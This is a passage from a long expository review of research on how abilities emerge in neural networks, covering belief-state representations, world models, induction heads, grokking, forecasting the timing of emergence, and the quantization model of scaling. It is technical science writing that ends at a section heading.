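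A second process in the 2024 study provides a better test. It emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. Suppose an observer knows that a new group of three has just begun and sees its first bit. Whatever that bit is, the second is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the observer will need the first bit to predict the third. The observer therefore needs two different belief states that give the same next-token probabilities. The network had kept information useful for later predictions. Distances between points in its representation matched distances between belief states with an R² of 0.95 (R² is the share of variation accounted for, and 1 is a perfect match), compared with only 0.31 for distances between next-token probabilities.

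The theory does not specify where in the network the belief states should be, so the researchers had some freedom in where to look for them. They found a good match only in all the layers combined, not in any single layer. The theory also does not require the representation to be linear. Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that solves this task perfectly without a linear representation.

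A recurrent network has to carry forward everything it will need in its internal state, so an optimal one provably contains the information in the belief state. This reasoning doesn't extend to a transformer, which can look back at earlier tokens, so the claim about transformers has to be tested. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, found geometry that the theory had predicted in transformers and in two kinds of recurrent network.

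### Predicting attention patterns and dimensions

Later studies derived more detailed predictions. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues studied how attention heads build belief states for Mess3 in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (2025). If x is the probability of moving to each of the other states, an earlier token's influence on the current belief is multiplied by 1 − 3x with every step. At x = 0.15, a token has 55% as much influence as the one after it. The researchers first noticed that attention weights in trained networks fell at this rate, so that match is an accommodation. They then assumed that attention performs this calculation and derived further predictions from that assumption.

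The theory implies that a network with one attention head should fail when x is more than 1/3, which makes the factor negative. At x = 0.4, for example, the process leaves its state 80% of the time, so evidence that it is in state 1 now is evidence against state 1 at the next step. A single head cannot represent this alternation because attention weights are never negative. Networks with one head did learn an incomplete geometry and made worse predictions, and adding a second head solved the problem, as predicted. The theory therefore connects the structure of the data to what a network of a given design can do.

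In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested whether transformers represent independent processes in a combined geometry or a separate one. They merged the outputs of five independent three-dimensional processes into single tokens, with nothing to show that each token had five parts. Tracking every combination of states together would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately would take only 5 × 2 = 10. In the trained networks, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in activations, where the combined geometry would have needed 135. Even networks with 480 dimensions, enough for the combined geometry, strongly tended to use the separate one.

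The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones, which linked the observer's uncertainty about the five processes. Tracking each process separately now gave worse predictions. The networks still settled into about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They expanded later, when there was enough noise to make the extra dimensions worthwhile. This suggests that networks first treat the parts of a process as independent and learn the connections afterwards.

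Othello-GPT may save space in a similar way. Each of the 64 squares can have three possible contents, so there are about 3 × 10³⁰ conceivable boards, far too many for a network to give each its own dimension. Tracking the squares separately takes about 128 dimensions, and Othello-GPT has 512.

### Larger models and ordinary text

Balcells and colleagues looked for belief states in six pretrained language models with up to 9 billion parameters. They gave the models prompts of 20,000 letters generated by hidden processes, 30 of which they had designed for the study. The models learned to predict the letters without further training. Linear probes recovered the belief states with peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. Editing the activations towards a chosen belief state shifted the models' predictions to match it, while inserting a random one did not.

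The high R² values overstate the evidence. For three of the four families of processes, activations from sequences without the long-range structure also gave surprisingly high values. The increase in R² with the real sequences was closer to what the theory predicted, and in two families the activations clearly contained information beyond next-token probabilities. The researchers had also selected processes that language models were likely to predict well. They could not establish whether the edits worked through the whole belief state or only the part that determines the next token.

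Jerpelea (2026) used text closer to ordinary language in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*. A 2-billion-parameter model wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea pushed its activations in one of eight directions. The active direction usually stayed the same from one token to the next, but sometimes switched to a neighbour on a ring of eight. Jerpelea then trained a small model on the text alone and tested whether a probe could read the probability that each direction was active. The probe's R² was 0.49, compared with 0.41 for a model trained on text in which the direction could switch to any of the other seven. Most of the fit therefore came from recognising the eight directions, and little from tracking how they followed one another.

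Jerpelea found a trace of the ring in the small model by averaging its activations for each direction and searching for a circular arrangement. Of 2,520 possible orders, the true one fitted best, while in the comparison model it did not stand out. But finding the ring took a targeted search, and nobody knows the hidden process behind real language well enough to search for it in the same way.

### Local rules and inaccurate maps

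A network can represent the state of a board correctly while computing it in a messy way. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) reports that Othello-GPT computes the board state from many local rules. One rule shifts the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs" if a player takes A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied. This rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct the result. The researchers also looked for neurons that detect the 1,036 local patterns that can make a move legal. In three of the layers, neurons that each promoted a single move detected 75% of these patterns almost perfectly.

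The researchers' best guess is that Othello-GPT has only a collection of rules, though they could not rule out a compact algorithm alongside them. A reader of their post replied that a compact algorithm may look much like a collection of rules when it runs in parallel. Another pointed out that a transformer cannot use its finished board for one move to calculate the board for the next, which excludes the most natural step-by-step method. The dispute matters for reliability because a collection of local rules is more likely to fail in rare positions. The editing results still show that the network uses the board, however it computes it.

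*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), by Keyon Vafa and colleagues, reports a clearer failure. They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. The models almost always suggested legal turns, but the street map implied by their answers included streets that do not exist, and the models performed poorly when given detours. A network can therefore score well on ordinary routes without an accurate map. Unlike the edited Othello boards, the detours exposed errors that the usual test had missed.

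In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the paths of planets, which it learned to predict accurately. They then trained it a little further to output the force on a planet. They reasoned that a model that had learned Newton's mechanics should pick this up easily and extend it correctly. But the formula that best described its outputs was a nonsensical force law.

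This result counts against Sutskever's strong claim that good prediction requires understanding the underlying reality. It is less damaging to the belief-state theory, which only requires a network to keep whatever helps it predict. Astronomers before Newton could predict a planet's path from the shape of its orbit without calculating a force. But a network with only this kind of knowledge may fail on tasks that need the underlying law, so accurate prediction does not guarantee the other abilities people might expect from it.

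### A theorem about capable agents

Richens and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment. This world model gives the probability that each action, in each state, leads to each possible next state.

The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, and that the agent can see the current state and get from any state to any other. The agent must also succeed at goals that involve several steps, at a rate not too far below the best possible. The researchers show how to recover the probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose an agent will try an action ten times and can choose which outcome to aim for. If it aims for more than six successes but not for more than seven, it is acting as if the chance of success were about 0.7. The estimates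 improve as the goals get longer and the agent gets better. An agent that pursues only immediate goals need not have a world model. Judging by its title, a follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to agents that cannot see the whole state.

The theorem applies to language models only if they can pursue many long goals, and next-token training does not ensure that they can. It also sets a weak standard for containing a model, because recovering a probability from answers to many carefully chosen questions does not show that the network stores it anywhere in a usable form. The first worry about probes was the same. Finally, the theorem implies that an agent with broad abilities must have an accurate world model, but it does not predict when training will produce either.

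### When an ability should appear

The world-model view makes one prediction about timing. If an ability depends on tracking some state, the network should represent that state by the time the ability appears. Some evidence fits this, since the match to the Mess3 fractal improved as the loss fell. But the conclusion depends on how accurate a network must be to count as having the ability. The one-layer Othello network chose legal moves about 95% of the time without using its internal representation of the board, while larger networks exceeded 99%. A tester who required 90% accuracy would conclude that the ability needs no world model.

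Predicting the model size or amount of training at which an ability will appear is much harder. A forecaster would need to know the hidden process behind the text and which parts of its state the network will leave out, because those omissions determine which abilities the network lacks. Shai and colleagues expect that networks trained on realistic data must compress the belief state, because it has more dimensions than the networks do. They describe how networks compress it as an open problem. The finding that networks learn separate parts before the connections between them is a start, but none of these studies forecast the scale at which a language model would gain an ability.

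The strongest evidence against the world-model view would be a transformer that predicts a known process almost perfectly, even in rare situations, although no probe can recover the belief state from any combination of its layers. The process would have to be one whose next-token probabilities do not reveal the belief state. A series of highly accurate networks in which researchers can read the belief state, but editing it never affects the output, would also count against the view. The same results in networks that predict poorly would be much weaker evidence, since a defender could say that the networks had not yet learned the process. A defender can always say this about natural language, because nobody knows what perfect prediction of it would look like.

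## The circuit-formation view

Supporters of the circuit-formation view hold that a model gains an ability when training forms the circuit, or set of components, that computes it. This view has a better chance than the world-model view of predicting when an ability will appear, because researchers can watch a circuit form, but nobody knows the hidden process that produces ordinary text.

The circuit-formation claim is more informative when researchers identify a circuit separately from the ability it is meant to explain, then predict how the ability will change if they alter or remove the circuit. If "circuit" meant whatever produces the ability, the claim would be true of every ability. Researchers have made the most progress with a circuit that continues repeated sequences and one that does arithmetic in very small networks.

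### How a model continues a repeated sequence

Suppose a story mentions the Dursleys, and the name comes up again later. The tokenizer cuts the name into "D", "urs" and "leys". Once the model has read "D" and "urs" for the second time, it can predict "leys" by using two attention heads in different layers. A previous-token head, in the earlier layer, adds to each position a record of the token just before it:

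| Position | Token | Record added by the previous-token head |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | urs | came after "D" |
| 3 | leys | came after "urs" |
| … | … | … |
| 42 | urs | came after "D" |

At position 42, an induction head in the later layer attends to position 3, whose record matches the current token, "urs". The head copies the token at position 3, "leys", making it more likely to come next. This works for any tokens, even random ones that never occurred together in training, so it does not depend on a memorised list of phrases. An ordinary transformer needs at least two layers to do this, because an earlier layer must write the records that the induction head uses.

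In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) argued that these heads account for much of in-context learning, a model's use of earlier text to improve its predictions of later text. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss is on the 500th token of a passage than on the 50th. In models with more than one layer, the difference was under 0.15 nats early in training. It rose to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed there. At 0.4 nats, the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

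Induction heads formed in the same short period, and the loss curve showed a visible bump, a stretch of unusually fast improvement. A change is visible in the loss curve only if it affects a great deal of text. Olsson and colleagues point out that learning arithmetic would make only a microscopic difference. Predictions for single words changed as one would expect from induction heads. In the opening of a Harry Potter book, models became much better at completing "Dursleys" after its first appearance. They became worse at predicting the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" earlier in the text.

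### Testing whether induction heads are the cause

Induction heads form at about the same time as in-context learning improves, but the timing alone is weak evidence that they cause the improvement. At this point in training, models might be learning to pass information between layers in general, which could lead separately to induction heads and to better in-context learning. For the largest models, there were also only about 15 saved versions to compare.

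Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture. An attention head weights earlier tokens by comparing a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token. In the altered models, each head could blend a token's key with the key of the token before it, so a single head could do the work of both heads in the circuit. If induction heads cause the improvement, one-layer models should now show it, and deeper models might show it earlier than before. They observed both. The one-layer result is hard to explain by a general ability to pass information between layers, since those models have only one layer.

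"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also tested the effect of disabling individual heads in trained models. In small attention-only models, disabling the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning. The paper did not run this test on its full-scale models, and it describes the evidence that induction heads provide most in-context learning in large models as correlational.

Singh and colleagues later confirmed the link in a more controlled setting in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), where they trained small transformers to label an item by finding a matching example in the prompt. The networks first learned to choose at random between the two labels in the prompt. Then the loss fell suddenly, just as induction heads formed, and accuracy reached 99.99%. Cutting the direct connection between the first-layer heads and the output barely affected the finished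 network but mattered earlier in training. The network had therefore used a cruder method before the circuit replaced it.

Large models may not keep relying on the circuit. Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that models use induction heads less for a task as they memorise it. A model can therefore keep an ability after it stops depending on the circuit that first produced it, which makes the ability harder to monitor through that circuit.

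### Grokking

A network can also improve suddenly long after it seems to have finished learning. In 2021, Power and colleagues reported this effect, which they called grokking, in networks that memorised their training examples, failed on new examples for a long time and then began to get them right.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens inside such a network. They trained one-layer transformers to add numbers modulo 113, so totals wrap round after 112 and 100 + 50 gives 37. The networks trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and soon got all of these right. Their accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when it rose to nearly 100%.

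The trained networks add by rotation. They turn each number into an angle, add the angles for a and b, and compare the result with the angle for every possible answer c. The comparison gives

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where k is a whole number that sets how far each step turns. The cosine is 1 when c is the correct answer. A single value of k would leave near-ties. With k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998. The main network in the study therefore used five values: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If they count equally, the correct answer has a total of 5, while the answer that is wrong by 8 has a total of only 1.4.

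The researchers confirmed this account by editing the network's output. Removing any of the five frequencies made the loss much worse, while removing everything else reduced it by 70%. They then used the same frequencies to examine saved versions of the network. One measure was the loss when they kept only the five frequencies. Another was the loss on the training pairs when they removed them, which shows how much the network still relied on memorised answers. Training fell into three stages:

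| Passes through the data | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | The network memorised the training pairs without using the five frequencies. |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | It gradually built the rotation circuit, while the loss on new pairs stayed flat. |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | It lost the memorised answers, and the loss on new pairs suddenly fell. |

In this network, the circuit formed before the jump, which contradicts a simple version of the circuit-formation view in which the ability appears as soon as its circuit exists. The ability appeared only once the network had removed the memorised answers that competed with the circuit. A smoother score for the answers would not have revealed the hidden progress, because the loss on new pairs is already continuous.

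Nanda and colleagues could calculate the internal measures only because they had already found the five frequencies in the finished network, so the measures did not provide early warning, even though they moved thousands of passes before accuracy did. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes this as the usual practice, in which researchers take a measure from a completed mechanism and apply it to earlier versions of the network. Nanda and colleagues also say that they had no general way to predict when the jump would come. Their edits are strong evidence about how the network adds, but their account of the stages describes training that had already happened.

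### Why a network replaces a solution that works

The network already got every training example right, so it is not obvious why further training would change its method. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, proposed an explanation based on weight decay, a common training technique that penalises large parameters. Training then minimises

total loss = prediction loss + α · P²/2

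Here P is the parameter norm (the square root of the sum of the squared parameters), and α sets the strength of the penalty.

A network gives each possible answer a raw score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. Even when every training answer is right, raising the correct answer's logit lowers the prediction loss by making the network more confident. But larger logits normally require larger parameters, which the penalty discourages. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces a large logit from a small parameter norm. When two circuits both fit the training data, further training should strengthen the more efficient one and weaken the other.

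On this account, grokking occurs only when a network learns a memorising circuit quickly and a more efficient general circuit more slowly. The researchers reproduced grokking in a simple simulation, with two adjustable look-up tables standing in for the circuits. When they made the general table less efficient, performance on new examples never improved. When the simulation learned both tables at the same speed, performance improved without a delay.

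The amount of training data determines which circuit is more efficient. A general circuit handles new examples without changing, so its efficiency should stay the same as the dataset grows. A memorising circuit has to store each new example, so it should become less efficient. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the general circuit needs a norm of 20 to produce logits of a certain size. To produce the same logits, the memorising circuit needs a norm of 10 for 500 examples, 20 for 1,500 and 30 for 3,000. The two circuits are equally efficient at 1,500 examples, which is the critical dataset size. Training should eventually favour the general circuit on larger datasets and the memorising circuit on smaller ones.

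### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

The idea of a critical size implied an effect that nobody had reported. If researchers take a network that has already grokked and continue training it on a small part of the same data, it should switch from the general circuit back to memorising. Varma and colleagues called this ungrokking. It differs from the familiar case where a network forgets old skills as it trains on new material, because here the training data contains nothing new and the network already answers every remaining example correctly.

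The theory also made two specific predictions about ungrokking. Final accuracy on new examples should fall sharply as the smaller dataset shrinks past the critical size. The strength of the weight decay should not affect this accuracy, because it does not change the relative efficiency of the two circuits.

Varma and colleagues trained networks on every pair in the modular addition task, then continued training on subsets of different sizes, with several strengths of weight decay. Accuracy dropped from very high to almost zero over a narrow range of subset sizes, and the curves for different weight decay strengths almost exactly overlapped. They found ungrokking in many other tasks too. They measured efficiency separately, using networks trained on random labels, which can only memorise, and networks in which the rotation circuit produced nearly all of the output. To produce logits of a given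 size, the memorising networks needed larger norms as the dataset grew, while the networks relying on the rotation circuit did not.

The other new behaviour was semi-grokking. With a dataset close to the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, so a network might end up with a mixture of both and reach only middling accuracy on new examples. The researchers trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 examples. At least six clearly semi-grokked, including one that settled at 83% accuracy.

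Semi-grokking is weaker support for the theory than ungrokking. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that the theory did not strictly imply semi-grokking, since training might instead have settled on one circuit or the other, so finding no semi-grokking in the 200 networks would not have refuted the theory. They also suspect that many of these networks would have reached full accuracy with longer training, in which case some semi-grokking may be slow grokking.

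Ungrokking is a good example of an intervention whose result was predicted by a theory, and a different result would have counted heavily against that theory. Other explanations of grokking at the time included sudden spikes in the loss and random drift among equally good solutions. Each could be fitted to the original observation, but Varma and colleagues knew of no other theory with such surprising predictions that had been confirmed.

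The theory is still incomplete. Grokking sometimes happens without weight decay, though more slowly, and Varma and colleagues can only suggest that ordinary training has a similar effect. They also cannot explain why the delay grows so steeply as the dataset shrinks, so the theory predicts which circuit the network will end up using but not how long the change will take. The sharp jump in these small tasks also depends on there being no circuits between the memorising and the general ones. Varma and colleagues expect language models to contain many circuits with a wide range of efficiencies and learning speeds, which would make sharp jumps less likely.

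### Predicting the time from training settings

For induction heads, researchers have managed to predict timing. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with different batch sizes (the number of passages a model processes before each update of its parameters) and context sizes (the length of each passage in tokens). They recorded when the strongest induction head began to develop and fitted a formula for the number of updates U:

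U = 573,000 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

Doubling the batch size B reduces the number of updates by about 23%, but each update uses twice as much text, so training takes about 55% more tokens. Doubling the context size C reduces the number of updates by about 35% and increases the number of tokens by about 30%.

In models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters trained with the same settings, size had no detectable effect on how much training it took for induction heads to form. Over this range, induction heads therefore emerge during training but not with scale.

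Aoyama and colleagues report a correlation of 0.986 between the predicted and observed numbers of training tokens in 35 models. This correlation overstates how well the formula predicts, because the researchers fitted it to the same models and because the number of tokens equals U × B × C, so the batch and context sizes appear on both sides of the comparison. A better test is how well the formula predicts updates for models left out of the fit, where it mostly accounted for 80% to 90% of the variation. That is a good result, and the formula also has the longest possible lead time, because a developer knows the batch and context sizes before training starts.

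The training data also determine whether induction heads form at all. They never formed in models trained on ordinary text with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer. The researchers then trained 60 models on artificial text in which they controlled how often a token reappeared within a passage and how often the same token followed it as before. When 10% of tokens were repeats, induction heads formed if the same token followed at least 30% of the time, but not if it followed 20% of the time. When it followed only 10% of the time, they never formed, however common the repeats were. A circuit therefore seems to need training text in which the pattern it uses is both common and reliable.

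### Predicting individual runs

The formula predicts the same emergence time for every run with the same settings, although the actual time varies between seeds. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tried to predict the time for each run separately. The paper is a single-author preprint about small models, and all the experiments ran on one graphics card, but its method comes closer than most to the standards for scoring a forecast.

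Howe first looked at public models. In Pythia models, the previous-token head was already well developed after 1.07 billion training tokens, but the induction score was only 0.019. By the next saved version, at about 2.1 billion tokens, the score was 0.93. The formula of Aoyama and colleagues gives about 0.8 billion tokens for these settings, which is somewhat early. The previous-token head also came first in two generations of OLMo, another open family. This order makes sense because an induction head needs the previous-token head's records. But public families usually offer only one run per configuration, so they cannot show whether the induction head forms earlier in runs where the previous-token head does.

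Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers with the same settings but different seeds on an artificial language containing repeated sequences. The forecasting rule triggered when the previous-token score reached 0.10. Howe counted the ability as present once repetition lowered the loss by at least 2 nats on two tests in a row. The models met this criterion between steps 5,650 and 7,400.

The runs triggered the alarm in almost exactly the order in which they gained the ability, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (1 would be a perfect match). The median lead was 975 steps, or about 15% of the training time up to that point. A rule based on the training loss, with the best threshold chosen afterwards, achieved the same correlation, but its median lead was only 50 steps, so it mostly detected the ability as it arrived.

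The range of times was narrow, so a forecast of step 6,500 for every run would have been off by at most 900 steps. The alarm did considerably better. Howe used half the runs to set an interval 300 steps wide, and it contained the true time in all 15 of the other runs.

Howe then froze the rule and published it in a dated public repository before training new models. The interval contained the true time in 10 of 10 runs with a wider network and less repetition in the text, and in 9 of 10 with a different artificial language. These registered forecasts could have failed, but ten successes in ten are still compatible with a true success rate of about 75%, and Howe both made the forecasts and ran the tests.

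The 300-step interval depended on the training settings. Halving the learning rate, which controls how large each update is, made the gap between the alarm and the ability 2.27 times longer. Halving the batch size had a similar effect. Looking back over 80 runs, Howe found that the ability appeared at about 1.19 times the step of the alarm, and registered a new forecast that it would appear at between 1.11 and 1.36 times that step. The forecast held in all five runs with a new learning rate. But this test was easier, because the new interval is much wider. For an alarm at step 5,500, it runs from about step 6,100 to step 7,500, which covers most of the range seen in the original 30 runs.

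### A language designed to cause false alarms

Howe also trained models that could not gain the ability, either because they had only one layer or because their training text had no repetition. The previous-token head never triggered an alarm in any of them. This is only limited evidence against false alarms, because in the simple language, keeping track of previous tokens helped a model only when sequences repeated.

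Howe therefore designed a language in which the previous token helped with prediction even without repetition. As Howe had predicted before running the test, the simple rule gave 10 false alarms in 10 models that could not develop induction heads. The first half of the circuit had formed because it was useful on its own, and the second half never formed.

A combined rule, which also required the model to show some initial benefit from repetition, gave no false alarms in the same 10 models. In 10 further runs that did gain the ability, the rule correctly predicted the order in which they gained it, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. The behavioural measure was also unreliable alone, giving early alarms in 2 of those 10 runs.

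Across all the experiments, the combined rule gave no false alarms in 33 models without the ability. A true false-alarm rate of 9% would still produce that result about 4% of the time, so a rate close to 9% remains possible. This estimate applies only to models that fail in the same ways as these 33, and other models may fail differently. The simple rule also had a perfect record until Howe built a language that exposed its weakness.

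An alarm can also fail when the training method changes. In Howe's earlier experiments on grokking, which covered 466 runs, some rules avoided false alarms because they were calibrated on normal training runs, but they gave no useful warning once Howe changed the training method. In one collection of runs, no rule could keep false alarms below 5%, because networks that would never generalise showed more signs of progress than networks that were about to generalise. Developers often change their training methods, so a rule that worked on past models may fail on the next one.

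### From small networks to large ones

A circuit found in a small model is useful for forecasting only if larger models solve the task in a similar way. Tigges and colleagues examined this in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024). One circuit they followed completes sentences such as "After Anna and Tom arrived, Tom handed the keys to" with "Anna". The overall method stayed the same during training and across model sizes, but larger models used more components to carry it out, and in some models the set of components changed considerably even late in training.

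An alarm attached to one particular head or neuron would therefore be fragile. A better alarm would search the whole model for any component that performs the same function, as the scores for induction heads do. Even then, we might learn little from it about what people can use the model for. Aoyama and colleagues cite evidence that models learn tasks from a few worked examples mainly through a different set of heads. An ability can also fade, as Howe found in the smallest Pythia model, where the induction score fell from 0.93 to 0.36 later in training.

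Finding the circuits behind more complex abilities has been slow. Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to explain models' behaviour by breaking them down into understandable parts. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, and that the team now concentrates on work likely to help safety within 18 months. One reason for the change is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output reveals less. The team has had more success translating a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic uses such tools to monitor its models. A year before Lindsey's update, Nanda and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

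These decisions concern what is practical, and do not show that abilities arise without circuits. But they matter for forecasting, because Howe's method requires knowing which part of a circuit forms first. Researchers knew this for induction heads because they had already analyzed the circuit in trained models. Nobody has a comparable description of how a model finds a security flaw in a large program.

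To measure false alarms, Howe also needed models that could not gain the ability, and setting the interval required many runs. A company training its largest model usually has only one run. The company could calibrate an alarm on smaller models if they acquired the same ability through the same circuit. If no existing model has the ability, there is no finished circuit to study, so a forecaster would have to guess what forms first by studying simpler abilities.

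## The view that loss is a sum of separately learned skills

According to the skill-unit view, models learn most skills as abruptly as they form induction heads, but few skills affect enough text to leave a visible bump in the loss curve. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) used this idea to derive the power law that loss follows. They call an indivisible piece of knowledge or skill a quantum, after Max Planck's assumption that energy comes in discrete amounts.

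### From separate skills to a smooth curve

The derivation makes three assumptions. At any moment, a model either has a skill unit or lacks it. It learns the most frequently used units first. And the share of tokens that a unit helps to predict falls as a power law of the unit's rank k:

p(k) ∝ k^(−(1+α))

Suppose also that each token depends on a single unit, and that learning the unit lowers the loss on its tokens from b to a. Once a model has learned the first n units, all its excess loss comes from tokens that need one of the others:

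L(n) − a = (b − a) · [p(n+1) + p(n+2) + …]

The sum in brackets is close to the area under the curve k^(−(1+α)) beyond n, which is proportional to n^(−α). This gives

L(n) − a ∝ n^(−α)

With α = 0.5, going from 100 units to 400 halves the excess loss, since 4^(−0.5) is 1/2. Halving it again takes 1,600 units.

With the same numbers, an ability can appear suddenly while the overall loss curve stays smooth. When the model learns its 401st unit, its excess loss falls by only about 0.125%. But the loss on tokens that need this unit falls from b to a, so someone who tests only that skill sees a jump.

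A real task may need several units. Michaud and colleagues expect sudden improvement if a task depends on one unit, or on several close together in the ranking, and gradual improvement if its units are spread out. The theory is hard to refute unless someone identifies the units independently, because a defender can explain any jump by saying that the task needs few units and any slow rise by saying that it needs many.

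Two further assumptions relate the number of units learned to model size and the amount of data. If every unit takes up the same number of parameters, the exponent for model size is also α. If a model has to see a unit used a fixed number of times before learning it, the exponent for data is α/(1+α), which is lower because each new unit is rarer than the last. With α = 0.5, the exponents are 0.5 and 0.33. The theory therefore predicts how two separately measured exponents are related, with no additional constant to fit.

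### Tests on artificial tasks

Michaud and colleagues first built a dataset of 500 subtasks that satisfied their assumptions. In each subtask, a network received a string of 100 bits and had to compute whether the number of 1s at three particular positions was odd or even. Extra bits identified the subtask, but the network had to learn the three positions itself. The researchers made some subtasks much more common than others, with α = 0.4.

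The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, at different times for different subtasks, while the average fell smoothly. Networks that were larger or trained on more data learned more subtasks, roughly in order of frequency. The exponents matched the theory less well. It predicted 0.29 for training steps, but the measured value was about 0.45, because a subtask ten times rarer took about 6.5 times as long to learn instead of the expected ten. The exponent for data was also too high when α was small, which the researchers attribute partly to stopping training before the networks had learned every subtask they could.

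This experiment shows that many small jumps can add up to a smooth power law. It provides little evidence about whether language works this way, because the researchers built the separate skills and their frequencies into the data.

Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, explained why each skill appears suddenly. In their model, the strength of a skill is the product of two adjustable numbers, and training changes each number at a rate that depends on the other. Progress is slow while both are small, then speeds up. After T training steps, the strength of skill k, as a share of its final value, is

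1 / (1 + C · e^(−r·p(k)·T))

C depends on the starting strength, and r depends on the learning rate and other settings. Frequency and time appear only as a product, so a skill half as common takes twice as long to learn.

This model has the right functions built in, but a real network must learn them. To correct for this, Nam and colleagues fitted one constant to a network that learned a single skill, then used it to predict when networks would learn five skills of different frequencies. With α = 0.6, the fifth skill should take about 13 times as long as the first. The skills began to appear at about the predicted times, but the networks took longer than predicted to master them.

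They made similar predictions for data and network size, with a separate constant for each. The constant for data was 800 examples per skill. A training set that mixed the five skills would need about 1,350 examples to include 800 of the most common skill, and about 17,700 to include 800 of the rarest. The predictions for network size were less reliable, because some small networks learned a rare skill in place of a common one. The times when skills appeared in a small transformer also followed the predicted power law.

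These results are stronger than an ordinary held-out fit, because a constant measured on one skill predicted when several others would be learned. But using the model to forecast requires knowing every skill's frequency and assuming that skills do not affect one another.

Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, tested what happens when a task needs two units. The correct answer was 0 if two hidden bits were both 1, and 1 otherwise. A network that can compute neither bit can do no better than give the answer 1 a probability of 3/4, for an average loss of 0.81 bits. If it can compute one of them, that bit is 0 half the time, and the answer must be 1. The other half of the time, the answer is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the loss is 1 bit and the overall average is 0.5 bits. In the run they describe, the loss on one such task fell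 to about 0.5 bits once the network could compute one of the hidden bits. It stayed there for roughly 10,000 steps, then fell again as the network learned the other. The height of this plateau follows from the task with no free parameters, although the researchers illustrate it with a single run.

### Looking for skill units in language models

Michaud and colleagues tested whether real language models behave this way by measuring the loss of seven Pythia models on about 10 million tokens. Average loss followed a power law with an exponent of 0.083 once they excluded the largest model, which did not fit. If this exponent is α, halving the excess loss would take about 4,200 times as many units.

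The loss on some tokens dropped at one particular model size, as it would if predicting them depended on a single unit. On most tokens, the loss improved at several sizes, and Michaud and colleagues suggest that those tokens depend on several units. They acknowledge, though, that learning may not be discrete at all. They also trained only one model at each size, so some of the sharp drops could be chance differences between runs.

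They then tried to find the units. For each of 10,000 tokens, they calculated how every parameter would have to change to improve the prediction. They grouped tokens for which these changes were similar, reasoning that such tokens probably rely on the same part of the network. They used only the smallest model, with 19 million parameters, and only tokens that it already predicted confidently and correctly. Many of the groups made sense, such as one in which the model continued a numbered sequence.

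If these groups correspond to skill units, their sizes should fall with rank at a slope of −1.08, given the exponent of 0.083. The researchers measured a slope of −1.24 and put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. On the artificial subtasks, where the true slope was −1.4, the same method gave about −1.1.

The agreement is therefore weak evidence. Also, the figure of 0.083 appears to describe the fall in the whole loss, while the theory concerns the excess above a floor. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a floor and found an exponent of 0.34 for model size. That would imply a slope of −1.34, which fits the measurement at least as well.

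Michaud and colleagues call the result tentative, and say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything models learn is discrete. They suggest forecasting when a model should learn a skill by estimating how often that skill would help to predict the training text. But they found their groups in a model that had finished training, using tokens it could already predict. Nobody has listed language skills and their frequencies before training, and it is unclear how anyone would count the tokens that a skill like finding security flaws makes easier to predict.

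In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) looked for sudden changes during training. When they grouped tokens by their ordinary loss curves, they found breakthroughs only very early on. They then split the changes in each token's loss into parts, one for each of several directions in which the parameters moved, and grouped the tokens again using those parts. Some groups now showed sudden drops that the ordinary loss curves had hidden. Many corresponded to points of grammar, such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

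This supports the idea that averages hide abrupt learning, even within the loss on a single token. It is less clear that the pieces are separate skills. Anyone who examines many directions and groups will find some abrupt curves by chance. The losses for some groups also diverged, falling on one kind of noun phrase while rising on a similar-looking kind. The original theory does not allow for such trade-offs, because in it each new unit only adds to what the model already knows.

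### Skills that wait for one another

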